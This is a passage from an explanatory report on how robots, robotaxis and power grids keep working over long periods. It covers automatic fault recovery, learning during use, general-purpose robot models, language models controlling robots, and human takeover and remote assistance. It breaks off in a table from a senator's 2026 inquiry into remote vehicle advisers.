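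Robots had little access to human help in the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. They had an hour to find objects underground, where radio signals hardly reach, and each team had one human supervisor outside. The leading teams sent several robots, had them drop radio relays, and programmed them to keep exploring when out of contact and come back to report. Team CERBERUS and the Australian research agency CSIRO's team each scored 23 of a possible 40 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break.

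On short missions, sending several robots can substitute for repair. If each of four robots has a 30% chance of breaking down within an hour and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all four in that hour is under 1%. Over months, a team that repairs nothing will lose all its robots.

Robotaxis still sometimes need people to come and recover them. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo's cars came to a stop almost 1,600 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, equal to about 4% of the number of stops. Although that share is low, some of those cars blocked emergency services while they waited to be retrieved.

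### The STRANDS deployments

The fullest record of robots recovering from faults over weeks comes from the STRANDS project, whose robots worked in a care home in Vienna and a security company's offices in Tewkesbury, England. They guided visitors, gave out information and checked whether fire doors were open. Hawes and colleagues report that the robots covered 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks over four deployments.

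| | Care home 2014 | Offices 2014 | Care home 2015 | Offices 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest lifetime** | 7 days 3 hours | 6 days 19 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 28 days |
| **Total lifetime** | 20 days 19 hours | 21 days | 27 days 8 hours | 35 days 3 hours |
| **Separate runs** | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| **Autonomy percentage** | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |
| **Tasks completed** | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
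| **Distance** | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |

The average run lengthened from about 28 hours in 2014 to almost nine days in 2015. Most early failures came from software that crashed or locked up. For 2015 the team wrote each program to keep running without the others, so any of them could restart without bringing down the rest. Monitoring software restarted programs that had crashed or were sending too few messages, and most programs ran only when the robot needed them.

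Seven runs ended in 2015. A decorator switched off one robot, bugs in the team's own software ended two runs, and faults in other software or hardware ended four. Typical problems that year involved USB drivers, power cables and the network. The team had aimed for 30 days. A later update to the robot's built-in software fixed the motor fault that had ended the 28-day run.

These endings were rare compared with the failures the robots recovered from. When a robot could not complete a movement, it worked through a list of remedies. The researchers counted a recovery attempt as successful if no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel.

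| Failure in 2015 | Remedies | Successful attempts | Unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask people nearby for a push | 177 | 148 |
| No usable path | Wait and retry, reverse along the route, then ask for help | 707 | 993 |
| Stuck on carpet | Drive the motors faster | 16 | 247 |

Most attempts failed, but a robot could try again. Retrying succeeded 900 times in about 62 days of operation, or roughly 14 times a day, and each success resolved a failure that might otherwise have ended a run. The robots did not need to diagnose these failures, because a blocked path usually clears. On carpet, where the cause remained, retrying nearly always failed.

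Self-charging made the long runs possible. The CoBots, four office robots at Carnegie Mellon University, covered 1,006 km, nearly nine times as far, but people had to charge them, and their 3,199 runs averaged under 25 minutes. According to Kunze and colleagues, the longest comparable run before STRANDS lasted 13 days.

### The Sobi trial

In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) tested a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover for 16 days, 12 of them working days. The robot patrolled one floor during office hours, covered 66.6 km and charged itself. Its autonomy percentage was 69%, mainly because charging took an average of two hours of each eight-hour working day.

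Sobi also tried the easiest remedies first. When it could not find a path, it waited and retried, then backed up, and finally messaged a supervisor, who could steer it from a web page. When it lost track of its position, it turned slowly on the spot, then restarted its localization software before asking for help.

| Problem | Simplest remedy | Next remedy | Requests to a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
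| No path | Wait and retry: 194 times | Reverse: 41 times | 5 |
| Position lost | Turn slowly: 76 times | Restart and turn again: 12 times | 4 |

The simplest remedies were used 270 times, and only nine problems reached a person. A request usually took the supervisor less than a minute.

People intervened four times without being asked. Twice, a software error kept the robot from receiving the command to charge. Once, the robot failed to dock and then shut down, so somebody had to switch it on again. The fourth time, the monitoring software kept restarting programs, ten times in under three minutes, and the robot could not continue. The researchers had designed the monitor to keep no memory of past events so that it would react immediately, which may be why it did not stop. Limiting the number of restarts and then requesting help would probably have broken the loop.

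Sobi averaged 56.7 hours between unrequested interventions, far longer than the 6 to 20 hours in Carlson and Murphy's survey, but its figure includes nights on the charger. It was away from its charging station for only 71.2 hours, so it had one unrequested intervention per 18 hours of work, or one intervention of any kind per 5.5 hours. The main improvement was that each failure took less effort to fix, since the supervisors could solve all but one of the problems without going to the robot.

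### Adapting to physical damage

Restarting software does not repair broken hardware, but a robot can sometimes work around the damage by moving differently. After a wheel on NASA's Mars rover Spirit stopped turning in 2006, engineers on Earth found that the rover could still drive backwards, dragging the wheel. *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that found such a workaround by itself, without first identifying the damage.

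Most of the work took place before the damage. A computer simulated about 40 million gaits (ways of walking) on an intact robot, sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and kept the fastest of each type. This produced a map of some 13,000 different gaits with their expected speeds. A robot with a broken leg then works as follows:

1. It tries the gait with the best expected speed for a few seconds and measures its actual speed.
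2. It corrects the expected speeds of similar gaits a lot and those of dissimilar gaits only a little.
3. It tries the gait that now looks best, with a slight preference for gaits whose speed is uncertain.
4. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed it expects from any untried one.

If a gait is expected to reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.10, the software lowers its speed estimate by 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.16, for a gait whose similarity to the first is 0.8, and by only 0.02 for one whose similarity is 0.1. If the failed gait relied on the broken leg, the next gait chosen will therefore probably put less weight on that leg.

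The robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes, including when it had lost a leg. The same method let a robot arm with jammed joints reach its target. The method works only if the map contains a gait that suits the damage and the robot has room to try several bad ones. A six-legged robot can stumble safely, but a two-legged robot could fall and damage itself further with each bad trial. Other software that learns from experience faces the same risk in its trials. The method also does not identify which part a technician should replace.

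### The self-healing power feeder

Power companies have automated isolation and recovery on *feeders*, the lines that carry electricity from a substation to a neighbourhood. When a branch touches an overhead line, a breaker cuts the power and restores it after a moment, because most such faults clear by themselves. If the fault is still there after a few attempts, the breaker leaves the power off for everyone on the feeder.

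A *self-healing* feeder has remotely controlled switches that divide it into sections, and one at the far end that can connect it to a neighbouring feeder. Suppose four sections in a row serve 500 customers each, and a tree brings down the line in section 2:

1. **Locate.** Sensors at the switches report whether the surge of fault current passed them. It passed the switch between sections 1 and 2, but not the one between 2 and 3, so the fault is in section 2.
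2. **Isolate.** Software opens the switches on both sides of section 2.
3. **Restore.** The substation breaker closes and supplies section 1. The switch at the far end connects sections 3 and 4 to the neighbouring feeder.

Within about a minute, 1,500 customers have power again. If the other 500 wait three hours for the repair, the outage totals 500 × 180 + 1,500 × 1 = 91,500 customer-minutes. If a crew instead took an hour to find the fault and operate the switches by hand, the total would be 180,000, so automation roughly halves the customer-minutes lost. A 2014 US Department of Energy review of five utilities found that automation cut customer-minutes by up to 51% for individual faults and the number of customers losing power by up to 45%.

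The neighbouring feeder needs spare capacity for this. If sections 3 and 4 use 2 megawatts each and the neighbouring feeder has only 3 megawatts spare, the software can reconnect just section 4. Spare capacity is lowest on hot evenings, when many people run air conditioning and equipment is under the most strain. Rooftop solar panels complicate the search for the fault, because they can feed current into it from the other side. Each automatic reclosing attempt can throw sparks from a fallen line, so utilities in California turn reclosing off when the fire danger is high.

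When a part failed, Sobi's supervisors and Deep Space 1's planner had to do without it or wait for help. A power feeder does both. Its software can limit the outage to one section, but that section may still have to wait for a crew to remove a fallen tree, for example.

### Wear and energy

Recovery software is least useful for problems that build up slowly. Unlike random faults, wear often gives warning before a part fails. For example, a drive motor might draw 10% more current than when it was new, with the excess growing by one percentage point a week. If engineers allow an excess of 25%, the motor has about 15 weeks left, and a technician can replace it on a planned visit. The STRANDS and Sobi runs were too short to reveal much about wear.

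Batteries wear too. The STRANDS robots could run for 12 hours on a charge. With a battery that had lost a fifth of its capacity, they would run for only 9.6 hours, so a robot scheduled to run ten hours between charges would run flat even though no part had failed. Software that decides when to recharge should therefore use the battery's measured capacity, not its capacity when new.

Energy limits how long many machines can operate. Kunze and colleagues call it the fundamental difficulty for long flights, which aircraft can extend by seeking rising air or landing to recharge. A wave glider, an unmanned craft propelled by waves, has covered 7,400 km in 221 days. NASA's solar-powered Opportunity rover worked on Mars for more than 5,000 Martian days, until a dust storm in June 2018 blocked the sunlight and it permanently stopped communicating.

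The need to recharge also makes other faults worse. Hawes and colleagues note that a robot stuck behind an obstacle may be unable to return to its charger. Three of Sobi's four unrequested interventions involved charging.

Waymo's cars got into the same trouble in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. After fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens got stuck in the crowds and traffic around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). More than 30 blocked the only parking area for the show for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and stopped in the road. Waymo's staff and the city's authorities needed several hours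 to get in and clear the cars, and tow trucks had to take some away. Waymo blamed the disruption on extreme congestion.

A car's energy reserve has to allow for time stuck in traffic as well as distance, as a rough calculation with assumed figures shows. Suppose a car heads for its depot, 15 km away, when it has 9 kilowatt-hours left. At 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, the trip takes 3.75 kilowatt-hours and leaves 5.25 spare, enough for another 21 km. But if the car's computers, sensors and air conditioning use 3 kilowatts while it stands still, the spare energy lasts only an hour and three-quarters.

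A car with an empty battery also can't pull over, try another route or respond to remote staff, and a breakdown truck has to get through the jam that the car is helping to cause. The easiest time to act was before the fireworks, when the city's plans for the evening were public and the cars could still have charged or stayed away.

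## Learning and adapting during use

Repair restores a machine to its original condition, but after a year of wear and new surroundings, that condition may no longer suit the job. The machine then has to adjust to its present circumstances, or its makers have to improve its policy. Engineers combine four methods, most of which change a neural network's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training.

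| Route | What changes | Signal | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied simulation | All the weights | A score that the simulator calculates | Before each release |
| Online adaptation | A short description of present conditions; the weights stay fixed | Recent commands and the movements that followed | Several times a second |
| Learning on site | Some or all of one machine's weights | Results of its own actions, labels from another sensor, corrections by people | Minutes to days |
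| Fleet learning | The weights of a shared model | Logs and corrections from every machine | Weeks to months |

### Practising in varied simulation

A robot can fall a million times in simulation without breaking anything, but every simulator gets friction, motor delays and the softness of a rubber fingertip slightly wrong. A policy trained in simulation may work only when those errors are present. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance on real hardware the *simulation-to-reality gap*. The usual remedy, *domain randomisation*, sets these quantities at random for each practice run, in the hope that the real values fall within the range covered.

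In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019), training began in a single simulated setting, and software widened the range of cube sizes, friction and other quantities whenever the network performed well enough. The network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It learned only to move the fingers, while a conventional algorithm chose which face to turn. The real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. These rates imply that it got 94% to 97% of individual turns right.

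A policy trained this way has to work across the whole range of conditions. Suppose a delivery robot drives at 3 metres per second on floors whose friction coefficient μ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Its stopping distance is v² ÷ (2μg), which is 1.5 metres on the most slippery floor and 0.6 metres on the least slippery. If the robot cannot tell the floors apart, it has to leave 1.5 metres everywhere. The policy also gets no practice with hazards that engineers left out of the simulator.

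### Inferring hidden conditions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, reduced that cost by having a four-legged robot estimate the hidden conditions as it walked. They trained it entirely in simulation:

1. They gave the walking policy facts that no real robot can read directly, such as the friction, the load and the strength of the motors, compressed into eight numbers.
2. They trained a second network to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of commands and joint movements.
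3. On the real robot, the second network renewed its estimate ten times a second, while the policy issued joint commands a hundred times a second.

The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without a failure. It got down a flight of steps on a trail in 70% of trials and over piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although the simulator had included no sinking or shifting ground.

The estimate needs a short history of movements because one movement can have several explanations. A 30-kilogram robot that pushes with 60 newtons should accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If it reaches only 1.5, it may be carrying a 10-kilogram load or climbing a slope of about 3 degrees. A push of 120 newtons would distinguish the two, because the robot would accelerate at 3 metres per second squared with the load and 3.5 on the slope.

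Online adaptation makes no permanent change to the network. When somebody removes the load, the estimate changes within a second. However, the method cannot represent conditions that never varied in training. Working around a broken leg, as the six-legged robot did by testing other gaits, takes a much wider search.

### Learning on site

Yan and colleagues distinguish three ways of training. In offline learning, engineers finish the model before release and leave it unchanged. Incremental learning adds data in stages, with human help if necessary, and emphasizes keeping old knowledge. In online learning, the robot trains itself as it works and uses the new model immediately, but it has no one to label its data. They describe a solution for detecting people, in which a detector that already works on one sensor labels examples for an untrained detector on a laser scanner.

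A robot can also learn from the results of its actions. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues trained a four-legged robot without a simulator, starting with it on its back. The robot learned a model that predicted its sensor readings after each action, and practised using those predictions between real attempts. It rolled over, stood up and walked within an hour. When the researchers began pushing it with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

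Developers of larger models now also report on-site training times in hours. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of data improved a robot's throughput on precise tasks. According to The Robot Report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data.

### Pooling a fleet's experience

If each robot meets a certain hazard about once a year, a fleet of 1,000 will meet it in about nine hours on average, and engineers can then correct the shared model for every machine. This works for hazards common to all the machines. Local details, such as which door sticks in one building, are better kept in that robot's own records.

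Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that run its π0.6 model at customers' sites. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists correct them. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's *pre-training*, the broad first stage of training before a model specialises, the robots needed 50% fewer interventions per load and had 42% fewer runs of repeated missed grasps. At Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, people step in when the model fails, and each correction becomes training data for the next version.

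The partners wrote these accounts themselves and have a commercial interest in good results. The comparison is still informative because Weave ran the same model with and without the pooled data. However, if the robot folds a shirt badly and nobody sees it, the fold counts as a success in the data and may even serve as an example of how to fold.

### General-purpose robot policies

The strongest current attempt at a domain-independent robot is the *vision-language-action model*. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), engineers start with a model that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, then adapt it to output robot movements. The adapted model receives camera images and a typed or spoken instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Developers hope that its knowledge from the web will carry over to objects and rooms that no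 robot has encountered in training.

Some of these models output movements as symbols, as a language model outputs words. If 256 symbols cover movements of the robot's hand of up to 10 centimetres either way, neighbouring symbols represent movements that differ by about 0.8 millimetres. Others pass the large model's internal features to a smaller network that calculates smooth motion. Most output an *action chunk*, a short series of movements that the robot carries out before it runs the model again. If a chunk lasts one second and the robot doesn't check its cameras in between, a person's hand reaching in at 1.5 metres per second can travel 1.5 metres before the robot responds. A robot near people therefore needs a faster protective layer beneath the model.

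Developers also arrange the parts of these models in different ways. A monolithic model uses a single network to turn images into movements. A dual-system model connects a slow reasoning part to a fast motor part, and the two are trained together. In a hierarchical design, the upper model outputs a readable step such as "open the drawer" and a separately trained policy carries it out.

### Unfamiliar places and long shifts

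*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots had rarely shown they could transfer a skill to new objects or places. The main exceptions were laundry folding and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's models had managed in unseen homes. In most other demonstrations, developers had tuned the robot for one task in one setting.

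In *RoboHarness* (2026), a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded in 1.7% of runs in one simulated test of visual distraction and 31.8% in another with added clutter. Adding software that kept a memory of earlier attempts and helped the model isolate the relevant objects raised success to 76.9% and 74.4%, without retraining. The model already had the movements it needed, but the unfamiliar scene had kept it from using them. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports a similar case with an air fryer, in which half an hour spent rewording the instructions raised success from 5% to 95%.

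The most prominent recent industrial trial used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced for Google DeepMind on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, picking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them in set containers. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said that this took only a few weeks of further training and that the robots lost little performance when they moved to the real line, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

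*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, points out that Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the pace of the line. What 96% means depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is one bracket, all ten brackets in a container are right only 66% of the time. If an attempt is one container, about one container in 25 is faulty and somebody still has to find it. A production line is also among the most controlled settings for a robot.

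Gemini Robotics has improved quickly between versions. In July, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the previous model had a success rate of 32% on a dustpan task with a five-fingered hand and 44% on tying a rubbish bag. For version 2.5, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists a rise from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The dustpan test had a different baseline from July's, and probably a different set-up.

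| Test | Setting | Result | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra's packing robots | Live warehouse, one full shift | 96.4% autonomy | Number and length of interventions |
| Package sorting by a humanoid from the company Figure | Conveyor belt, one uncut hour | Over 95% success, four times slower than a worker | Other types of package |
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Two car plants | 96% success | Number of attempts, duration, pace |

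*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) proposes a common measure for such runs:

intervention rate = time steps in which the robot had stopped or asked for help ÷ all time steps

The rate is averaged over all runs, and the paper recommends reporting it with the success rate and the settings of the detector that triggered the requests. If Ultra's figure refers to time, its intervention rate was 3.6%, or about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. That could be one long intervention or a hundred ten-second corrections. All three runs were also much shorter than the best STRANDS robot's 28 days, though that robot had far simpler skills.

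### Language models as robot operators

In autumn 2026, general language models overtook specialised models on several robot tests. The general models control a robot by writing and running code, so they can use any machine with a software interface.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times in different scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then started afresh with a copy of those files in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This is another form of learning during use, and it is unusually transparent because an engineer can read and correct the resulting text.

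OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Results varied sharply by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, and every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. But over 90 episodes the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

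The robotics company XDOF tests each model on two real robot arms, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. All 143 earlier attempts to unfold the shirt had failed.

These systems are slow and expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. This delay rules out quick reactions, which is why the essay *Robot-Use Agents* lists latency among the main limits, along with reliability in safety-critical work.

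How a language model is connected to a robot also affects its performance. Anthropic tested models from before the autumn and found that they mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but fell behind the policy Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Dirty lenses and lost memory are ordinary events in a long deployment, and similar conditions reduced performance in tests. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that noisy or obstructed images lowered every model's score. When the testers removed the record of past actions, the system placed a block in its box in two of four layouts instead of all four, repeating the same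 movement in the failed runs.

### Learned switching on power grids

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line without changing any power station's output. Suppose 900 megawatts flow from A to B along two routes, and the first has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of the second. Power divides in inverse proportion to impedance, so the first route carries 600 megawatts and the second 300. If the first route's limit is 500 megawatts, operators can reconnect the lines inside a substation so that the current on that route takes a longer path. Once the impedances are equal, each route carries 450 megawatts.

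Finding the right switching action is hard because there are so many options. A substation with six connections and two busbars (the metal bars that join them) allows 2⁵, or 32, arrangements. A grid with 36 such substations has 32³⁶, or about 10⁵⁴, combinations. A choice that works well now may also leave the grid poorly prepared for the evening peak. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves a policy by trial and reward, suits such long sequences of choices.

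In 2019 France's transmission operator, RTE, began the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions to test software agents on a simulated grid. The agents run the grid in five-minute steps for days at a time, and a blackout ends the run. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot et al., 2021) reviews the 2020 contest, which drew over 300 participants. In one track, an opponent disconnected lines without warning. In the other, the mix of wind, solar and conventional power varied, and agents faced mixes absent from their training. On a scale from 0, for doing nothing, to 100, the winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored about 59 in the first track and 26 in the second. The second track's grid was also much larger, so the gap can't be attributed to the unfamiliar mixes alone.

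In the next contest, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot and colleagues required agents to warn an operator ahead of time when they had little confidence in their own actions, and limited how much of the operator's attention each agent could use. The researchers expected operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future because the reliability requirements were too high for purely autonomous agents. Later contests added batteries and a higher share of renewable power.

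No transmission operator has publicly reported letting a learned agent switch its live grid. The closest thing in a control room is GridOptions, at the Dutch operator TenneT, which uses conventional optimisation to suggest substation arrangements for the following day. People decide whether to use them. A learned agent would depend on the same inputs as existing software. The agents in the competitions can simulate a switch before making it, but in Ohio in 2003 that simulation would have run on a model that showed a dead line as still in service.

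### How learning can make a machine worse

**Forgetting.** Suppose the delivery robot stores one number for floor grip and, after every stop, moves it a tenth of the way towards the value it has just measured. After a rainy week the number is 0.3. After 30 stops on dry floors it has risen to 0.78, and the robot expects to stop in 0.6 metres. On the next wet floor the robot needs 1.5 metres. Neural networks can lose whole skills in this way, because many skills share the same weights.

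Engineers can mix old examples into the new training data, or make important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Neither remedy is enough for the robot's single number. Training on equal shares of wet and dry examples would bring it to 0.55, which is wrong on both floors. The robot also needs an input that distinguishes the floors.

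**Unsafe trial and error.** A learner has to try actions whose results are uncertain. If a robot experiments on 1% of its 1,000 daily steps, and one experiment in 500 breaks something, it will break something every 50 days on average. That is 20 failures per million steps, almost six times the maximum rate for a 90% chance of a month without failures. Practicing in simulation avoids most of these failures. A verified fallback controller can also block dangerous experiments, but only if its model includes the dangers.

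**Wrong feedback.** Yan and colleagues note that online learning is sensitive to errors in its first examples, and their early system therefore started from at least one example that a person had labelled. Their later method multiplies the odds from each detection (the probability that the object is a person divided by the probability that it isn't), which treats every detection as independent evidence. If a detector mistakes another robot for a person with 70% confidence in ten frames in a row, the combined odds are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the system trains on a wrong label with 99.98% confidence.

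A policy that compensates for a weakening motor keeps the robot working but removes the change in behaviour that would have alerted a technician. Maintenance staff therefore need a record of how the policy has adapted, such as a friction estimate that has risen for weeks.

**Outdated safety tests.** Updates leave less time to gather evidence about each version, as with Waymo's software. A robot maker that released a new version every week would need about 120 robots to collect, within that week, the 850,000 clean steps that a month-long run calls for. A robot that changes its own weights every night never has a tested version. Makers can replay recorded failures on each new version, release it to a few machines first and keep the old version ready. These measures catch known faults better than new ones.

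A system's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. Changes in wording alone raised the success rate on the air fryer task from 5% to 95%, and a careless edit could have the opposite effect. Engineers therefore also have to test instructions, notes and remembered cases.

### Will scale solve novelty?

Supporters of large-scale training argue that whether a situation is unfamiliar depends on past experience. They say a model trained on enough kitchens can treat a new one as a variation on those, even if nobody has listed what might be in it. Rivière and Denain report supporting evidence from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a broadly pretrained model with single-task specialists in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs. After fine-tuning, the general model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task.

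The pace of improvement also favours this view. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of one set of household challenges says he had expected inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but more video demonstrations were enough. Developers may also be able to get data more cheaply by filming people than by steering robots. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that adding video of people roughly doubled Physical Intelligence's results on some tests of generalisation, though success could still depend on the lighting or an object's position.

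Sceptics doubt that more of the same data is what robots need. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, as saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. The autumn's results count against the strong form of that claim, since general language models now lead robot rankings. They are weaker evidence that scale alone is enough, because Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra's robot skill was far above what its coding ability and general intelligence predicted, and suspects that its makers trained it specifically for robots.

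Long tasks provide better evidence for the sceptics. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's success rate on a simulated benchmark of long tasks from 58.4% to 81.5% by adding a memory of key moments, a check before each action and a way to go back after a failure. Giving the model a longer history added only 5.4 points. RoboHarness achieved a similar gain with a frozen model. Supporters can answer that larger models will perform these functions themselves, and coding agents that keep their own notes already do some of this. But in that case the improvement comes from better design as well as greater size.

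Neither side has yet tested its position on the rare failures that matter most over months of work, because benchmarks measure common ones. If both figures counted the same kind of step, going from the 4% failure rate at Mercedes-Benz to 3.5 per million would mean cutting failures by a factor of 11,400, or halving them 13 to 14 times. Weave halved its interventions once by pooling its data. At one halving every three months, the rest would take more than three years, and the later ones would probably be harder because they concern the rarest failures.

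## Calling on people for help

Until failure rates fall far enough, a machine that works for months will sometimes need help from people, and its operators have to arrange who provides it, from where and with how much control.

A remote person can give *advice*, by answering a question or suggesting a path, while the machine's software keeps driving. In *remote driving*, that person steers and brakes. In a *takeover*, someone on the spot, such as the driver of a Level 3 car or a technician beside a robot, does the work. "Remote assistance" can mean either advice or control from a distance, but the car industry uses it only for advice.

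Remote driving tolerates the least delay. If camera pictures take a quarter of a second to reach a person and the command takes as long to return, a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 7 metres during the delay, not counting the person's reaction time. Remote driving also requires one person for each machine. An adviser, by contrast, can spend several seconds on a question from a stopped car and then help another car, so a few advisers can serve a large fleet.

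Robotaxi companies mostly rely on advisers who wait for questions and roadside crews who fetch cars the advisers cannot get moving. In grid control rooms, software such as TenneT's GridOptions suggests actions, and the operators make the decisions and do the switching, either by remote control or by phoning a crew. Robot fleets use a mixture of remote and on-site help. Supervisors could steer Sobi from a web page, the STRANDS robots asked passers-by for a push, and remote specialists correct Weave's laundry robots as they fold.

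### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about the people who remain after engineers automate a process. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator those they could not automate. In practice the operator watches the system and takes over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Their manual skill fades without use, and so does their knowledge of how the process behaves, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing the result. They also lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they then need more skill and less other work than usual. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most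 operator training.

Suppose a car needs its driver to take control once every 100 miles. Someone who travels 10,000 miles a year takes control 100 times and stays in practice. If engineers make the car a hundred times more reliable, the same person takes control once a year, probably in conditions that much better software could not handle.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, though she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Grid companies use simulators, and after the 2003 blackout NERC told them to give every control-room operator at least five days a year of emergency training and drills with realistic simulations.

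### Experiments on taking over

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they had far more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge was more right about knowledge than about manual skill, at least for people who learned to fly by hand before they used automation.

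Experiments with drivers mostly measure how long they take to regain control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take back control of a simulated car on a motorway in non-urgent conditions. The median driver needed about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if reading, but the slowest took over 20. A designer who allows only the median time would therefore give half of drivers too little.

Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. A car at 110 kilometres per hour travels more than a kilometre in that time. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning decided faster but generally responded worse, so a quick reaction does not show that the warning was long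 enough.

People in simulators expect something to happen, so they probably perform better than they would in real driving. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman crossing the street while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

Remote advisers who wait for questions don't have to watch for hours, but they have less context than a driver who takes over. The driver has at least been in the car, while the adviser sees each scene for the first time and may have only seconds to understand it.

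### What seven companies told a senator

Most of what the public knows about these advisers comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven developers of self-driving vehicles. His office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Where the advisers work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | May a distant person move the vehicle? |
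|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
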